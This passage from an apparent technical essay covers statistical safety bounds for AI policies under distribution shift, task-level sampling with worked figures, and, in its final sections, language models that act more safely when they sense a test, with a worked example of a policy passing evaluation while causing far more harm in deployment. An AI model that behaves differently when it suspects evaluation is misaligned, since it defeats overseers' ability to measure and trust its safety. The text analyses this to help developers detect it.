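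Giguere and colleagues created these shifts by resampling fixed populations, so the shifts matched the assumptions exactly and the experiments test the algorithm but not the assumptions. The most important assumption is that only the sizes of the groups change, while the people within each group stay the same. This is doubtful for hostile users, who learn from one another. If they found a new attack that raised the harm rate for hostile prompts from 11% to 30%, the even mix would have a harm rate of 15.5%, which is above every bound in the table.

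Some methods do allow for changes within groups. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) limits the distance between the old and new distributions, then uses each group's size and the mean and variance of the policy's loss in that group to calculate the worst average loss within that distance. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) bounds how much a gap between groups can grow under a limited shift, without assuming what caused the shift. Its example is an income classifier trained on US state data from 2014, whose accuracy and fairness can both get worse on data from 2018.

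Choosing the distance is difficult. A simple measure is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, and a harm rate can rise by at most this amount. When hostile prompts go from 10% to 50%, the distance is 40 percentage points, so the bound on the harm rate is 42%, although the true rate is 6%. A bound that allows for every possible change of a given size will often be too loose to use, and a developer who chooses a small distance to get a tighter bound needs some reason to believe that the two distributions are that close.

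### Sampling tasks instead of episodes

Sometimes the new cases do not belong to any of the old groups. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) found that policies with a perfect record in their training environments could still fail dangerously in new ones. Rerunning such a policy in the training environments, even thousands of times, would not reveal this.

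The remedy is to sample whole tasks. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) treats each task or environment as one draw from a population of tasks and gives guarantees for tasks outside the training set. Suppose a policy is unsafe in 10% of all tasks. If the developer tests it on 20 randomly chosen tasks, there is a 12% chance that it is safe in all of them. Running each task 1,000 times instead of ten does not change that figure.

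A guarantee for new tasks has to account for chance both in which tasks the developer drew and in what happened when the policy attempted them. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a confidence bound for each task with a bound on how well the results carry over to new tasks. For a simple version, suppose the developer wants to show, with δ = 0.05, that at most 5% of tasks have a harm rate above 1%.

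1. Give half of δ to the choice of tasks. If more than 5% of tasks were unsafe, the chance of drawing 72 safe ones in a row would be below 0.95⁷², which is 2.5%. So 72 tasks are enough, provided that all of them are safe.
2. Divide the other half of δ among the 72 tasks. Each test then has an error level of 0.035%, and a task passes after 793 attempts without harm.

The total is about 57,000 attempts. If the developer made them all in one task, the results would show that the harm rate in that task is extremely low, but they would provide almost no evidence about the other tasks.

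For a language model, a task might be a company that uses it, a kind of request, or a style of attack. If the developer wants to know how the model handles new templates, a test set of 5,000 prompts made by filling in 20 templates is closer to 20 cases than to 5,000. The guarantee still requires new tasks to come from the same population as the old ones, so it does not cover a form of attack that did not exist when the developer drew the sample.

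### Policies that behave differently when tested

A language model may behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that models took fewer covert actions against their instructions when they were more aware of being evaluated.

The effect on a safety test can be very large. Suppose a policy treats 95% of test prompts and 5% of real prompts as tests. Its harm rate is 0.1% when it believes it is being tested and 5% when it does not. On the held-out prompts, the harm rate is

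0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.35%,

and in deployment it is

0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 5% = 4.8%.

With a limit of 1% and a few thousand held-out prompts, this policy would pass nearly every time. More prompts of the same kind would only bring the estimate closer to 0.35%, because they would show the same signs of being a test. The policy could have learned to be more careful with prompts that look like those in its safety training, without any intent to deceive.

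If a policy behaves differently when it recognises a test, there is a distribution shift between prompts that look like tests to it and prompts that do not. Reweighting would work if the developer knew which held-out prompts the policy had taken for real ones. If there were about 50 of these among 1,000 prompts, and none led to harm, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate for such prompts would still be 5.8%. If the policy recognises every test prompt, reweighting cannot help, because the data contain no examples of how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, just as a log contains no evidence about actions that the old policy never took. The policy's written reasoning may show that it suspects a test, but the policy could also suspect one without writing so.

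The developer therefore needs held-out cases that look like real use. One source is a random sample of recent prompts from consenting users, including the surrounding conversation and any tools the system would have. To check how realistic the test prompts are, a developer can mix them with real ones and ask another model to tell them apart. If that model succeeds, the policy may be able to do so too. If it fails, that is weaker evidence that the policy can't, because the policy might notice something the other model missed. After release, people can label a random sample of the policy's real responses to measure its harm rate in deployment directly, although some users will already have been exposed to the harm.
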